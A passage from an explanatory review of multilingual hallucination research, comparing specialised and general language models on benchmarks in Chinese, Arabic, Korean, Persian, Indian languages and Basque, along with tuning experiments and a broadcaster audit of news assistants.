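| 14 | Qwen 3 (Thinking) | 55 | 76 | 65 |
| 20 | DeepSeek-R1 | 52 | 68 | 60 |

The best Chinese model, Doubao 1.5 Pro, finished 13 points behind GPT-5. On factuality alone, the 14 American models averaged 54 and the 23 Chinese ones averaged 41. These averages partly reflect which models the researchers chose, because the Chinese group includes many less prominent ones. But five American models scored higher on factuality than any Chinese model.

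The final ranking can mislead readers interested mainly in factual errors. OpenAI's o3 ranked above both Doubao entries because of its perfect faithfulness score, although its factuality score was 8 to 11 points lower than theirs. The tests also include spotting other people's errors, so the scores are not hallucination rates, and a factuality score of 57 doesn't mean that 43% of answers were false.

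Doubao 1.5 Pro came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so the gap in their results may partly reflect seven months of progress. All the models in the table are more than a year old, and current models could rank differently.

### Arabic and Persian

*AraHalluEval* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) compared four Arabic models with four general models of similar size. The models answered 300 Arabic questions without supporting text, and native speakers checked the answers for seven types of factual error, including wrong names, wrong dates and vague answers. An answer can contain several types of error, so the average number per answer can exceed one. The last column below excludes vague answers, which don't necessarily contain a false statement.

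| Model | Group | Factual errors per answer | Without vague answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allam 7B | Arabic | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Fanar 9B | Arabic | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | General | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Jais 6.7B | Arabic | 1.01 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General | 1.13 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 | General | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Bloom 7B | General | 1.34 | 1.05 |
| Noon 7B | Arabic | 1.41 | 1.16 |

Allam and Fanar did better than all four general models, Jais came fourth, and Noon was the worst of the eight. If vague answers don't count, Jais moves up to first. It made few false claims partly because it gave vague answers to about half the questions and often failed to follow instructions.

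The Arabic models as a group made significantly fewer factual errors than the general models (p < 0.001), but the difference was small. The test appears to have compared 1,200 answers from each group. If so, the published statistic means that a random answer from an Arabic model had more errors than one from a general model about 45% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the groups were equal. The test also assumes that the answers are independent, but they came from only four models per group.

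Noon, a version of Bloom with extra training on Arabic tasks, made slightly more factual errors than Bloom. Fanar's developers further pretrained Google's Gemma 2 9B on a trillion Arabic and English tokens. Fanar's good result could come from that training or from Gemma 2 itself, which had one of the lowest hallucination rates in the 30-language study. Alansari and Luqman tested Gemma 3 rather than Gemma 2, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

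Models that answered questions well did not always summarise well. On summaries of 100 Arabic news articles, Allam again did best among the smaller models, but Fanar did worst of all those tested. The overall difference between Arabic and general models was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

Allam did almost as well on the Arabic questions as DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, when faithfulness errors were included. But GPT-4o made half as many factual errors as Allam, so an Arabic user with access to a large general model would gain little from Allam's advantage over models of its own size.

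*PerHalluEval* (2025) found no significant difference between models trained specifically for Persian and other models. It tested 12 models on hallucinated answers and summaries, some of them about Persian culture. With so few models, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also mainly measures whether models can detect hallucinations in text, and the news experiment with GPT-4 suggests that this ability can differ from the ability to avoid hallucinating.

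### Korean and Indian languages

Korean provides the best evidence that a specialised model can beat much larger general ones. *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on 938 questions about Korea. People wrote the questions, on subjects from history to television, and kept only those that at least one of four strong models got wrong.

| Model | Group | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
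|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCX SEED 14B | Korean | 31.6% | 6.1% | 62.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | General | 28.3% | 0.0% | 71.7% |
| Kanana 1.5 8B | Korean | 27.7% | 1.2% | 71.0% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | Korean | 17.2% | 1.2% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | General | 17.2% | 0.1% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 15.6% | 0.2% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | General | 10.5% | 1.0% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 5.3% | 2.1% | 92.6% |
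| VARCO 8B | Korean | 5.3% | 4.8% | 89.9% |

HCX SEED 14B got twice as many questions right as Llama 3.1 70B, which is five times its size. Kanana 8B got five times as many right as Llama 3.1 8B. Ko and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data for these Korean models contained a larger share of Korean text. This is plausible, but the developers rarely publish such figures.

The researchers' results don't support their further claim that Korean models consistently outperform much larger general ones. EXAONE 32B did worse than Gemma 3 27B. VARCO 8B, an adaptation of a Llama model, got no more questions right than Llama 3.1 8B, and its slightly lower share of wrong answers came from abstaining more. Several of the researchers work for Naver, which makes HCX SEED. The model's lead is so large that bias is unlikely to explain it, but an independent test would be more convincing.

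Models specialised for Indian languages did no better overall on the *BHRAM-IL* benchmark than the best general models of similar size. Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English. The benchmark covers maths, reasoning and language exercises as well as facts, so its main score, from 0 to 1, is not a hallucination rate.

Krutrim-2, an Indian model with about 12 billion parameters, scored 0.29 when the instructions were in English, compared with 0.31 for Google's Gemma 3 12B and 0.19 for Mistral NeMo 12B. When the instructions were in the same Indian language as the question, Krutrim-2 still scored 0.29, ahead of Gemma, which fell to 0.27, and Mistral NeMo, which fell to 0.11. The smaller Qwen3 8B scored higher than Krutrim-2 in both conditions, with 0.42 for English instructions and 0.35 for Indian-language ones.

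The results depended on the subject, much as they did in Chinese. Gemma 3 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did better than Krutrim-2 on general facts, while Krutrim-2 did slightly better on facts about India. The other Indian model, Navarasa 2.0, scored no more than 0.07 overall. It continues text rather than answering questions and often produced empty or badly formed replies, so its score may reflect formatting more than knowledge.

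### What these comparisons cannot show

In all these tests, the specialised and general models differ in more than their language training. On the open questions in C-FAITH, Llama 3.3 70B had a hallucination rate 12 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B, and the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 72B was another 12 points lower. The two Llama models are the same size and come from the same American company, so a 12-point gap can arise without a difference in language specialisation.

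Comparing models of the same size rules out only size as an alternative explanation. One model with 8 billion parameters may have been trained on several times as much text as another, on better text, or on more encyclopedia articles like those the questions are based on. Developers seldom publish enough detail about their training data to check.

It isn't clear which models count as specialised. *Chinese SimpleQA* treats Qwen 2.5 as a Chinese model, but *AraHalluEval* treats it as a general one, and Alansari and Luqman note that it supports 29 languages. Comparing Chinese and American models is therefore partly a comparison of countries, where the companies' budgets, release dates and use of Chinese text all matter.

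The tests also treat abstentions differently. HalluQA counts most refusals as hallucinations, while Ko and colleagues accept "I don't know" but mark a reply wrong if it falsely claims that no record exists. A specialised model that often abstains could therefore look worse than a general one on HalluQA but better on Ko and colleagues' test.

Among the models Ko and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 70B ranked first on the English SimpleQA and HCX SEED 14B ranked eighth. HCX SEED ranked first on the Korean test. These rankings don't isolate the effect of language either, because the questions also changed from mostly American and British subjects to Korean ones.

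### Testing both models in both languages

A better comparison uses the same questions for both models in both languages. Suppose a specialised model has a hallucination rate of 34% in Chinese and a general model has 59%. These are roughly the averages for the Chinese and American models in the whole-book reading study. The English rates in the table below are invented, because that study had no English version.

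| | Specialised model | General model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 34% | 59% | 25 points |
| English, first possibility (invented) | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| English, second possibility (invented) | 30% | 55% | 25 points |

In the first case, the models are equally reliable in English, so the specialised model's advantage is specific to Chinese. In the second, the specialised model leads by the same amount in both languages, so its Chinese result is not evidence of an advantage specific to Chinese. Subtracting its lead in English from its lead in Chinese gives the part that is specific to Chinese, which is 25 points in the first case and zero in the second.

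The result of this calculation is harder to interpret if the questions are much easier in one language. Suppose the English rates were 10% for the specialised model and 17% for the general one. The specialised model's lead would shrink from 25 percentage points in Chinese to 7 in English, which suggests that most of it is specific to Chinese. But the specialised model would still hallucinate about 40% less often in both languages. Researchers should decide before the test whether to compare percentage points or proportions.

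Ko and colleagues translated their questions into English, checked the translations by hand, and tested the same models again.

| | HCX SEED 14B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Korean: correct | 31.6% | 15.6% |
| Korean: wrong over all questions | 62.3% | 84.1% |
| Korean: wrong over attempted questions | 66.4% | 84.3% |
| English: correct | 8.5% | 27.2% |
| English: wrong over all questions | 46.7% | 32.4% |
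| English: wrong over attempted questions | 84.6% | 54.0% |

HCX SEED, the Korean model, did better than Llama on all three measures in Korean but worse on all three in English, even though the questions were about Korea in both languages. Greater knowledge of Korea doesn't fully explain its advantage in Korean, because HCX SEED could use much less of that knowledge when asked in English.

Kanana 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are a fairer comparison because they are the same size. Kanana's accuracy was 22 percentage points higher than Llama's in Korean but only 4 points higher in English, so most of its lead was also specific to Korean.

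HCX SEED answered a smaller share of all questions wrongly in English than in Korean only because it abstained on 45% of the English questions and 6% of the Korean ones. With its reasoning mode on, it abstained on less than 1% of the English questions. Its correct answers in English rose from 8.5% to 15.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 84.1%.

The Arabic results suggest the opposite. Alansari and Luqman tested Allam and four larger general models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, in English and in a manual Arabic translation. They counted any answer that didn't match the reference as a hallucination.

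| Model | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Allam 7B | 66.6% | 61.6% |
| o3 | 64.9% | 54.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 52.4% | 49.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 44.8% | 42.5% |

Allam's rate was 13 points above the average of the other four in both languages, so it had no advantage specific to Arabic on these questions. But TruthfulQA was designed around misconceptions common in English, which gives an Arabic model little chance to use local knowledge. The Korean questions, by contrast, were all about Korea. A complete test would include local and international subjects in both languages, to separate knowledge of a country from the ability to answer in its language.

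Even then, the comparison would show only that a model has an advantage in one language. HCX SEED's Korean results could come from the mix of text in its original pretraining, from later tuning, or from both, and only training experiments can separate these causes.

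## Training experiments on language-specific tuning

When researchers train copies of one base model differently, any difference in the copies' answers must come from that training or from chance. Comparing one model before and after tuning still leaves some doubt about what caused a change, because any additional training can change a model. To attribute an improvement to Chinese text, for example, researchers also need a copy trained on a similar amount of other data. Few experiments include such a control. Most also measure correct answers rather than hallucinations, so they show only indirectly how often a tuned model makes things up.

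### Four ways to tune the same two models

Von Rad and colleagues built PolyFact from Wikidata, a public database of facts. PolyFact has 58,807 facts, each written as a multiple-choice question in twelve languages, including English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. They trained models on 56,324 of the facts and tested them on 2,039 others.

They started with about 100,000 facts and discarded 41% because of ambiguous answers, doubtful translations and other faults. They also replaced the wrong options because, in an early version, a program with no factual knowledge could score 70% by choosing whichever option was most often the right answer to other questions. This method worked equally well in every language, so it could have made a model look consistent across languages without any knowledge of the facts. With the new wrong options, the program scored 29%, close to the 25% expected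 from guessing.

The researchers tuned OLMo 2 7B, which learned mostly from English text, and Qwen 2.5 7B, which learned from a more multilingual mix. They compared four methods of post-training:

- Supervised tuning trains the model to reproduce the right answer in each language separately.
- DCO trains the model to give matching answers similar probabilities in different languages.
- CM-Align uses the model's own behaviour in English as the standard for the other languages.
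- GRPO is a form of reward training, which scores the model's own answers.

In the reward training, the model makes eight attempts at each fact, answering once per language in each attempt. The scoring described earlier takes off half a point for an invented answer that matches none of the options, so an attempt with ten right answers, one wrong option and one invented answer scores 9.5. A perfect attempt scores 13, including the bonus point. The model learns nothing from a fact if all its answers earn the same score, so training concentrates on facts that it gets right only some of the time or only in some languages.

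The half-point penalty for invented answers also applies to "I don't know", because it matches none of the options. A random guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, so this reward could make a model more likely to guess than to admit ignorance.

None of the main results is a hallucination rate. On PolyFact, the researchers counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so the model could neither invent an answer nor abstain. They also tested recall on KLAR, the set of facts from *Lost in Multilinguality*, by having the model write its own short answer, but they counted a false name, nonsense and "I don't know" all as failures.

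The table adds the published changes to the scores of the untuned models. The first column covers nine high-resource languages.

| Model and method | Multiple choice | Free-form, trained languages | Free-form, other languages | Facts right in all twelve languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, untuned | 46.7% | 24.6% | 13.3% | 1.7% |
| Supervised tuning | 50.8% | 25.9% | 13.0% | 1.8% |
| DCO | 47.6% | 30.9% | 17.3% | 6.4% |
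| CM-Align | 49.8% | 36.4% | 22.2% | 4.3% |
| Reward training | 49.4% | 33.0% | 19.2% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, untuned | 54.2% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 5.3% |
| Supervised tuning | 61.1% | 50.5% | 39.9% | 8.7% |
| DCO | 59.4% | 47.1% | 35.9% | 11.8% |
| CM-Align | 57.1% | 53.3% | 39.0% | 6.9% |
| Reward training | 59.4% | 57.1% | 44.0% | 7.7% |

Supervised tuning raised accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by 4 to 7 points, but raised free-form recall in the trained languages by only 1.3 points for OLMo and 2.8 for Qwen. The models seem to have learned mainly how to handle the multiple-choice format.

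Reward training raised Qwen's free-form recall by 9.4 points, more than any other method. It raised OLMo's by 8.4 points, but CM-Align raised it by 11.8, perhaps because English is a better guide for a model that learned mostly in English. Average recall also rose across the ten languages not used in training, with large gains for OLMo in Dutch and Vietnamese. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on tuning in the language concerned.

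Some of the gain comes from more coherent answers rather than better recall. Before reward training, OLMo's most common failure was producing random numbers, the word "what" or a mixture of languages. Von Rad and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to fewer answers of this kind. Such answers rarely mislead readers, so the number of believable false answers probably fell by less than the gain in accuracy.

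OLMo's free-form accuracy after reward training rose from 7.9% to 20.7% in Arabic and from 9.8% to 15.2% in Chinese. The researchers conclude that the training narrows the gap between strong and weak languages, because the weak ones improved most in relative terms. However, the gap between English and Chinese grew from 53 percentage points to about 58, because English accuracy rose by 17%, from 62.9% to about 74%. The results for single languages also need some caution, because the main text names Greek and Hebrew as the only languages that got worse, while an appendix names Russian as the only one.

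#### Continued pretraining on translated talks

The researchers also tested whether continued pretraining on translated TED talks before the other methods would help. The extra pretraining lowered free-form recall in the trained languages by 7.5 points for OLMo and 8.8 for Qwen. The other methods also gave worse results when they followed it, though the researchers did not test this combination with CM-Align.

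| Free-form recall, trained languages | OLMo 2 | OLMo 2 with continued pretraining | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 2.5 with continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No post-training | 24.6% | 17.1% | 47.7% | 38.9% |
| Supervised tuning | 25.9% | 15.6% | 50.5% | 38.0% |
| DCO | 30.9% | 17.5% | 47.1% | 38.8% |
| Reward training | 33.0% | 29.9% | 57.1% | 46.0% |

Qwen ended up slightly worse after continued pretraining and reward training together than with no tuning at all.

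Von Rad and colleagues think the continued pretraining disrupted how the models produce answers without erasing their knowledge. OLMo's results fit this explanation, because its multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. Qwen's fit less well, because it also lost 5.2 points on multiple-choice questions in high-resource languages. The format of the training text may be part of the cause. Several translations of the same passage appeared one after another, which could teach a model to continue in another language instead of answering.

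These results don't show that continued pretraining always harms recall, because the talks contain few of the facts tested and 235.5 million tokens is very little text for this purpose. PolyFact also covers tuning in twelve languages at once, so it can't show the effect of concentrating on one.

### Continued pretraining in one language

#### Basque

*BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) compared Meta's Llama 2 with Latxa, a version of Llama 2 further pretrained on Basque text, mostly news. The test has 4,756 questions with three options each. About half concern Basque culture, such as the birthplace of the pelota champion Julian Retegi, and the rest concern general subjects, such as who wrote the music for the James Bond films. Professional translators produced the English version from the Basque original.

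Asking both kinds of question in both languages helps to separate new facts from better Basque. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

| Subject | Language of the question | Llama 2 | After Basque training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque culture | Basque | 37.4% | 64.9% | +27.5 |
| Basque culture | English | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.5 |
| General | Basque | 54.2% | 72.2% | +18.0 |
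| General | English | 77.7% | 73.6% | −4.1 |

The model must have learned facts from the Basque text that it could use in English, because better Basque wouldn't help it answer English questions about Basque culture. On general subjects, the model improved by 18 points in Basque while getting slightly worse on the same questions in English. It could already answer most of them in English, so the training mainly helped it understand the questions and recall the answers in Basque. The largest gain, on questions about Basque culture asked in Basque, probably came from both new facts and better Basque.

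After the Basque training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11 points lower on general questions in English, and the two larger models scored 3 to 4 points lower. A test with only such questions would have made the training look harmful.

Etxaniz and colleagues also tried machine-translating the questions about Basque culture into English, which lowered the accuracy of the tuned 70-billion-parameter model from 64.9% to 46.3%. With professional translations, accuracy was 62.6%, so nearly all of the loss came from poor machine translation rather than from the use of English.

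As in PolyFact, the models had to choose an option. A wrong choice shows that the model lacked the fact or couldn't use it, but not that it would have stated a falsehood if it had been allowed to abstain.

#### Japanese

In *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with Japanese. They created the Swallow models by training Llama 2 on about 100 billion additional tokens, over 400 times as many as in PolyFact. Nine-tenths of the text was Japanese, and the rest was English to limit forgetting. They also added 11,176 Japanese tokens to the vocabulary.

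The table compares three tests. NIILC has short questions in Japanese, and JSQuAD has Japanese questions about a supplied passage. Both are scored by how many characters the answer shares with the reference. TriviaQA has factual questions in English and is scored by exact match with the reference.

| Model | NIILC (Japanese, from memory) | JSQuAD (Japanese, with a passage) | TriviaQA (English, from memory) |
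|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.1 | 79.2 | 62.7 |
| Swallow 7B | 59.7 | 85.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 41.7 | 85.3 | 72.6 |
| Swallow 13B | 64.0 | 90.1 | 58.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.6 | 90.8 | 82.4 |
| Swallow 70B | 69.6 | 91.8 | 77.6 |

Scores rose much more on NIILC, where the models answer from memory, than on JSQuAD, although better Japanese should help on both tests. Fujii and colleagues conclude that the models acquired new knowledge about Japan. That is probably true, although Llama 2's high scores on JSQuAD left less room for improvement there. The researchers also didn't ask the NIILC questions in English, so some of the gain could come from facts that Llama 2 had already learned in English but couldn't recall in Japanese. NIILC has only 198 questions, but a gain of 17 to 26 points is too large to be due to chance.

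The Japanese training raised the smallest model's failure rate on English TriviaQA questions from 37% to 52%, even though a tenth of the new text was English. The largest model's failure rate rose from 18% to 22%. A developer who tunes a small model for one language may therefore make it less reliable in another.

Leaving English out of the training data altogether can be worse, even for the language being improved. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) found that models trained with and without English became equally good at predicting text in the new language. But the models trained without English soon lost much of their ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, and later did worse on tasks in the new language. Fluency in a language is therefore a poor sign that a model will answer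 questions well in it.

#### Persian with some facts removed

The Basque and Japanese experiments do not show how much of the gain came from facts in the new text and how much from better use of facts learned in English. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* measured this directly for Persian. The researchers chose 500 facts and trained several copies of a small English model on Persian text. For some copies, they first removed sentences from the text that could have taught the model those facts.

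The copies have 572 million parameters and were trained on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, plus some English to limit forgetting. Each test question has five possible answers, and the wrong ones are deliberately similar to the right one. For example, the wrong options for an Iranian's birthplace are other Iranian cities.

| Training text | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
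| English only | 55.2% | 26.0% |
| Persian only | 32.8% | 35.0% |
| English, then all the Persian text | 52.6% | 46.6% |
| Same, without sentences naming both subject and answer | 52.8% | 40.0% |
| Same, without any sentence naming the subject | 51.6% | 32.4% |
| Same, with unrelated sentences removed instead | 54.2% | 47.2% |

Training on the full Persian text raised accuracy in Persian by 20.6 points. When all sentences about the subjects were removed, the gain was only 6.4 points, so about two-thirds of the improvement depended on those sentences. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text did not change the gain, so the smaller quantity of training data doesn't explain the drop.

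Removing the subjects also meant that the model never saw their names in Persian, which could have made the questions harder to understand. To check this, the researchers put the names back in neutral sentences that contained none of the facts. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. The researchers suggest that the repetitive sentences may themselves have done some harm, so the check is inconclusive.

Starting from an English model still helped. The model trained only on Persian scored 35.0%, more than 11 points below the one trained on English first and then on the same Persian text. The English training may have supplied some of the facts, or it may have made the model better at learning them from Persian.

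English helped much less with local subjects. When the Persian text contained nothing about the subject, the model could give 41.5% of the general facts it knew in English, but only 25.0% of those related to Persian culture, which is about what a model with no Persian would achieve. The typical Persian subject appeared 284 times in the English training text, compared with 196,000 for a general subject. For questions about local culture, developers probably need text in the local language, as the Basque results also suggest.

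These models are very small by current standards, and Persian and English use different scripts. A larger model, or one tuned for a language closer to English, might carry over more facts. The two-thirds to one-third split shouldn't be applied to Chinese.

### Training against hallucination

The experiments so far try to make models know or recall more. Two others aim at hallucination itself and measure it more directly.

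#### Reasoning in English first

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CCL-XCoT*, taught two models about Singaporean culture in English and tested whether they could answer in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. During continued pretraining, they pulled the models' internal representations of a sentence and its translation closer together, first with 100,000 pairs of sentences per language and then with 10,000 pairs of paragraphs. They then trained the models on worked examples in which the model reasons and answers in English before giving the answer in the language of the question.

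Language experts judged the answers to 500 factual questions. An answer passed only if it was complete and had no factual errors. The table shows the share of answers that failed, calculated from the published pass rates, for Gemma 7B and then Llama 3.1 8B. CrossIn is an older method that trains on translated material.

| Training | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions only | 91% / 96% | 84% / 82% | 99% / 98% |
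| English instructions, plus retrieved documents | 47% / 42% | 50% / 48% | 70% / 69% |
| CrossIn | 50% / 51% | 49% / 47% | 72% / 74% |
| Reasoning in English | 52% / 50% | 45% / 59% | 62% / 57% |
| Reasoning in English, with sentence pairs | 32% / 31% | 38% / 41% | 45% / 49% |
| Full method | 29% / 26% | 34% / 37% | 40% / 45% |

The full method lowered the failure rate in every language, by 45 to 70 percentage points. But the comparison with models trained only on English instructions exaggerates its value, because those models were given no examples of how to answer in the other languages, while the full method used 3,000 per language. In Tamil, over 90% of the bad answers from the English-only models were unrelated to the question, so almost any training in Tamil would probably have helped.

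CrossIn is a fairer comparison. The full method's failure rate was lower than CrossIn's by 21 to 25 points in Chinese, 10 to 15 points in Malay and 29 to 32 points in Tamil. The full method also did better than giving the model retrieved documents, although that approach depends heavily on search quality.

An answer can fail the test because it is incomplete, even if it contains no hallucination. For example, an answer that correctly explains Singapore's "kampong spirit" but leaves out its origins fails if the question asks for both. The paper doesn't give separate rates for incomplete and false answers. After the full training, the remaining errors in Chinese and Malay were mostly in details such as years and road names, where a reader could easily miss them.

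The method works by giving the model better access to what it knows in English. The tuned Llama model answered 94% of the questions correctly in English, so it had nearly all the facts it needed, but it still got a quarter of the questions wrong in Chinese. Reasoning in English would probably help much less with facts the model learned only from Chinese text.

#### Learning from bad translations

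In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) trained ALMA-7B-R, a translation model based on Llama 2, on its own mistakes. They had it translate 2 to 10 million English news sentences into each of five languages and used an automatic detector to find translations with little relation to the source. Native speakers confirmed serious errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones.

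For each bad translation, the model produced 40 alternatives and a second program picked the one closest in meaning to the English. The researchers then trained the model to prefer that alternative to the bad translation. The number of pairs ranged from 671 in German to 8,349 in Chinese.

The table gives the number of hallucinated translations in a separate test of about half a million sentences per language. The last column shows the results when training also included ordinary pairs of better and worse translations.

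| English into | Before | Hallucination pairs only | With ordinary pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 179 | 5 | 4 |
| German | 39 | 2 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 388 | 37 | 35 |
| Russian | 196 | 2 | 0 |
| Chinese | 2,192 | 74 | 80 |

The average hallucination rate fell from 0.127% of sentences to 0.005%, a reduction of 96%. In Chinese, the rate fell from about one sentence in 220 to one in 6,000. Training on hallucination pairs alone lowered the average score for translation quality from 81.8 to 80.8. Adding the ordinary pairs raised the score to 81.6 without increasing the average hallucination rate.

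Hallucination rates also fell in three languages that the new training left out, from 0.164% to 0.007% in Spanish, from 0.256% to 0.007% in Italian and from 0.399% to 0.077% in French. Quality hardly changed on average, although French lost 0.7 points. As in PolyFact, some of the benefit to a language evidently doesn't depend on training in that language.

The model had to be trained on both the bad translation and the good one. When Tang and colleagues trained it only to reproduce good translations, the average hallucination rate fell to 0.078%, but hallucinations became more common in Czech, German and Icelandic. When they trained it only to prefer good translations to bad ones, it produced more than 83,000 hallucinations in Russian.

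The 96% reduction depends on the detector, which the researchers used both to choose the training pairs and to count the remaining errors. A model can learn to stay just below the detector's threshold. With a stricter threshold that also flags milder errors, the reduction was 75% on average and only 44% in German. A separate check for repeated phrases also showed an improvement, so the effect is real, but it may be smaller than 96%.

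Endless repetitions made up 58% to 86% of the original errors, depending on the language. Removing them makes a translation tool more useful, but it doesn't show that the same training would stop a model from inventing a date or name when it answers a question.

### When tuning teaches new facts

Tuning can also increase hallucination. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024) showed that teaching a model new facts through questions and answers can make it forget old ones. They tested Google's PaLM 2 in English. To find out what it knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of examples. They classed a fact as highly known if the model's preferred answer was right every time, and as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even when they randomly sampled its answers many times.

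The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy fell as it learned them. Early in training, a copy trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly. After 50 passes through the data, when it had memorised all the new facts, it answered only 55.8% correctly. A copy trained only on highly known facts scored 98.4% after 50 passes.

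Gekhman and colleagues summarised the results for all their mixtures in a formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and *u* is the share that consists of unknown facts it has learned to answer. Suppose half of the training questions are known and half are unknown. If training stops when the model has learned all the known ones and none of the others, *k* is 0.5, *u* is 0, and the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6%. If training continues until the model has learned everything, accuracy falls to 36.4%. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts therefore avoids most of the harm, but the model also learns fewer new facts.

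Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a way to avoid much of this trade-off. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the model already knew peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. They repeated the training with a penalty for predictions that moved too far from those of a copy saved after a first round of training on known facts. The drop in accuracy shrank to about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts.

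Similar names seem to cause much of the forgetting. After the model learned that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, it began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced such names with random codes, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. They didn't test whether the same thing happens across languages, but if it does, teaching a model about many new Chinese people could confuse it about others with similar names.

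The mix of new and known facts in the training data also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a year of death, a university and a field of study. When every training fact of one type was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Accuracy fell much less when the training data still included some known facts of that type. Adding a few known facts near the end of training also restored much of the lost accuracy.

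*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also found that fine-tuning a model on information about new people quickly damaged what it had learned about others, and that adding old data to the training mix only partly solved the problem.

This matters for language-specific tuning because a set of Chinese questions and answers is likely to contain many facts that an English-trained model doesn't know. The supervised tuning in PolyFact used tens of thousands of facts and didn't lower free-form recall in the trained languages. But the models went through the data only once, and Gekhman and colleagues found that most of the harm comes later in training. The English losses after continued pretraining in Basque and Japanese could be partly the same effect, although those experiments didn't separate known facts from new ones.

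Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, came closer to testing this by language. They had GPT-4o write 100 questions and answers in English about an imaginary future, such as how people track their health in 2048, and translated them into 16 other languages with Google Translate. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B on the same facts in each language.

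GPT-4o mini took three training passes to reach about 80% accuracy in high-resource languages such as Chinese and Danish, and eight in low-resource languages such as Tamil and Zulu. Its final accuracy was above 90% in the high-resource languages and about 80% in the low-resource ones. After learning new facts in English, the model answered 97% of the questions correctly in English but only 19% in Zulu.

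A developer who wants to add facts in Tamil may therefore need more passes through the data than one adding facts in Chinese. The extra passes could also cause more forgetting, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure what the models forgot.

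## Deployed assistants, and what a multilingual test must do

Most of the training experiments tested models without web search. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can search before they answer, which gives them access to recent news and local rules missing from their training data. Searching also adds new ways to fail, such as finding an outdated page, finding nothing useful in the user's language, or misreading a good source. Researchers who audit assistants therefore ask the kinds of questions that users ask and check the answers against what was true that week.

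### News answers in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audiences and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Four broadcasters asked in English, and the others translated the questions into their own languages, such as Georgian, Lithuanian and Spanish. Each broadcaster also told the assistants to use its own reporting where possible.

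Journalists then rated 2,709 answers. The table gives the share with significant problems for all answers, then for the lowest and highest of 23 groups. Each broadcaster has one group, except Finland's Yle, which has two because it tested both Finnish and Swedish.

| Significant problem | All answers | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those below, or added opinion | 45% | 26% | 67% |
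| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Missing context | 14% | 4% | 24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% | 17% |

The widely quoted 45% figure isn't a hallucination rate. Its largest category, sourcing, includes answers with no links as well as faithfulness hallucinations, where the cited page doesn't support the claim. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and no other assistant exceeded 24%. The 20% figure for accuracy problems is closer to a factuality hallucination rate, although it includes outdated information.

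In its press release, the EBU (2025) concluded that the problem "is not tied to language, market or AI assistant". The results show that serious errors occur in every language tested, but not that they are equally common. Each of the 23 groups had only about 120 answers. If the true rate of accuracy problems were 20% in every group, chance alone would typically spread the results from about 13% to 27%. The actual range was 8% to 40%, so some of the variation probably reflects real differences between groups.

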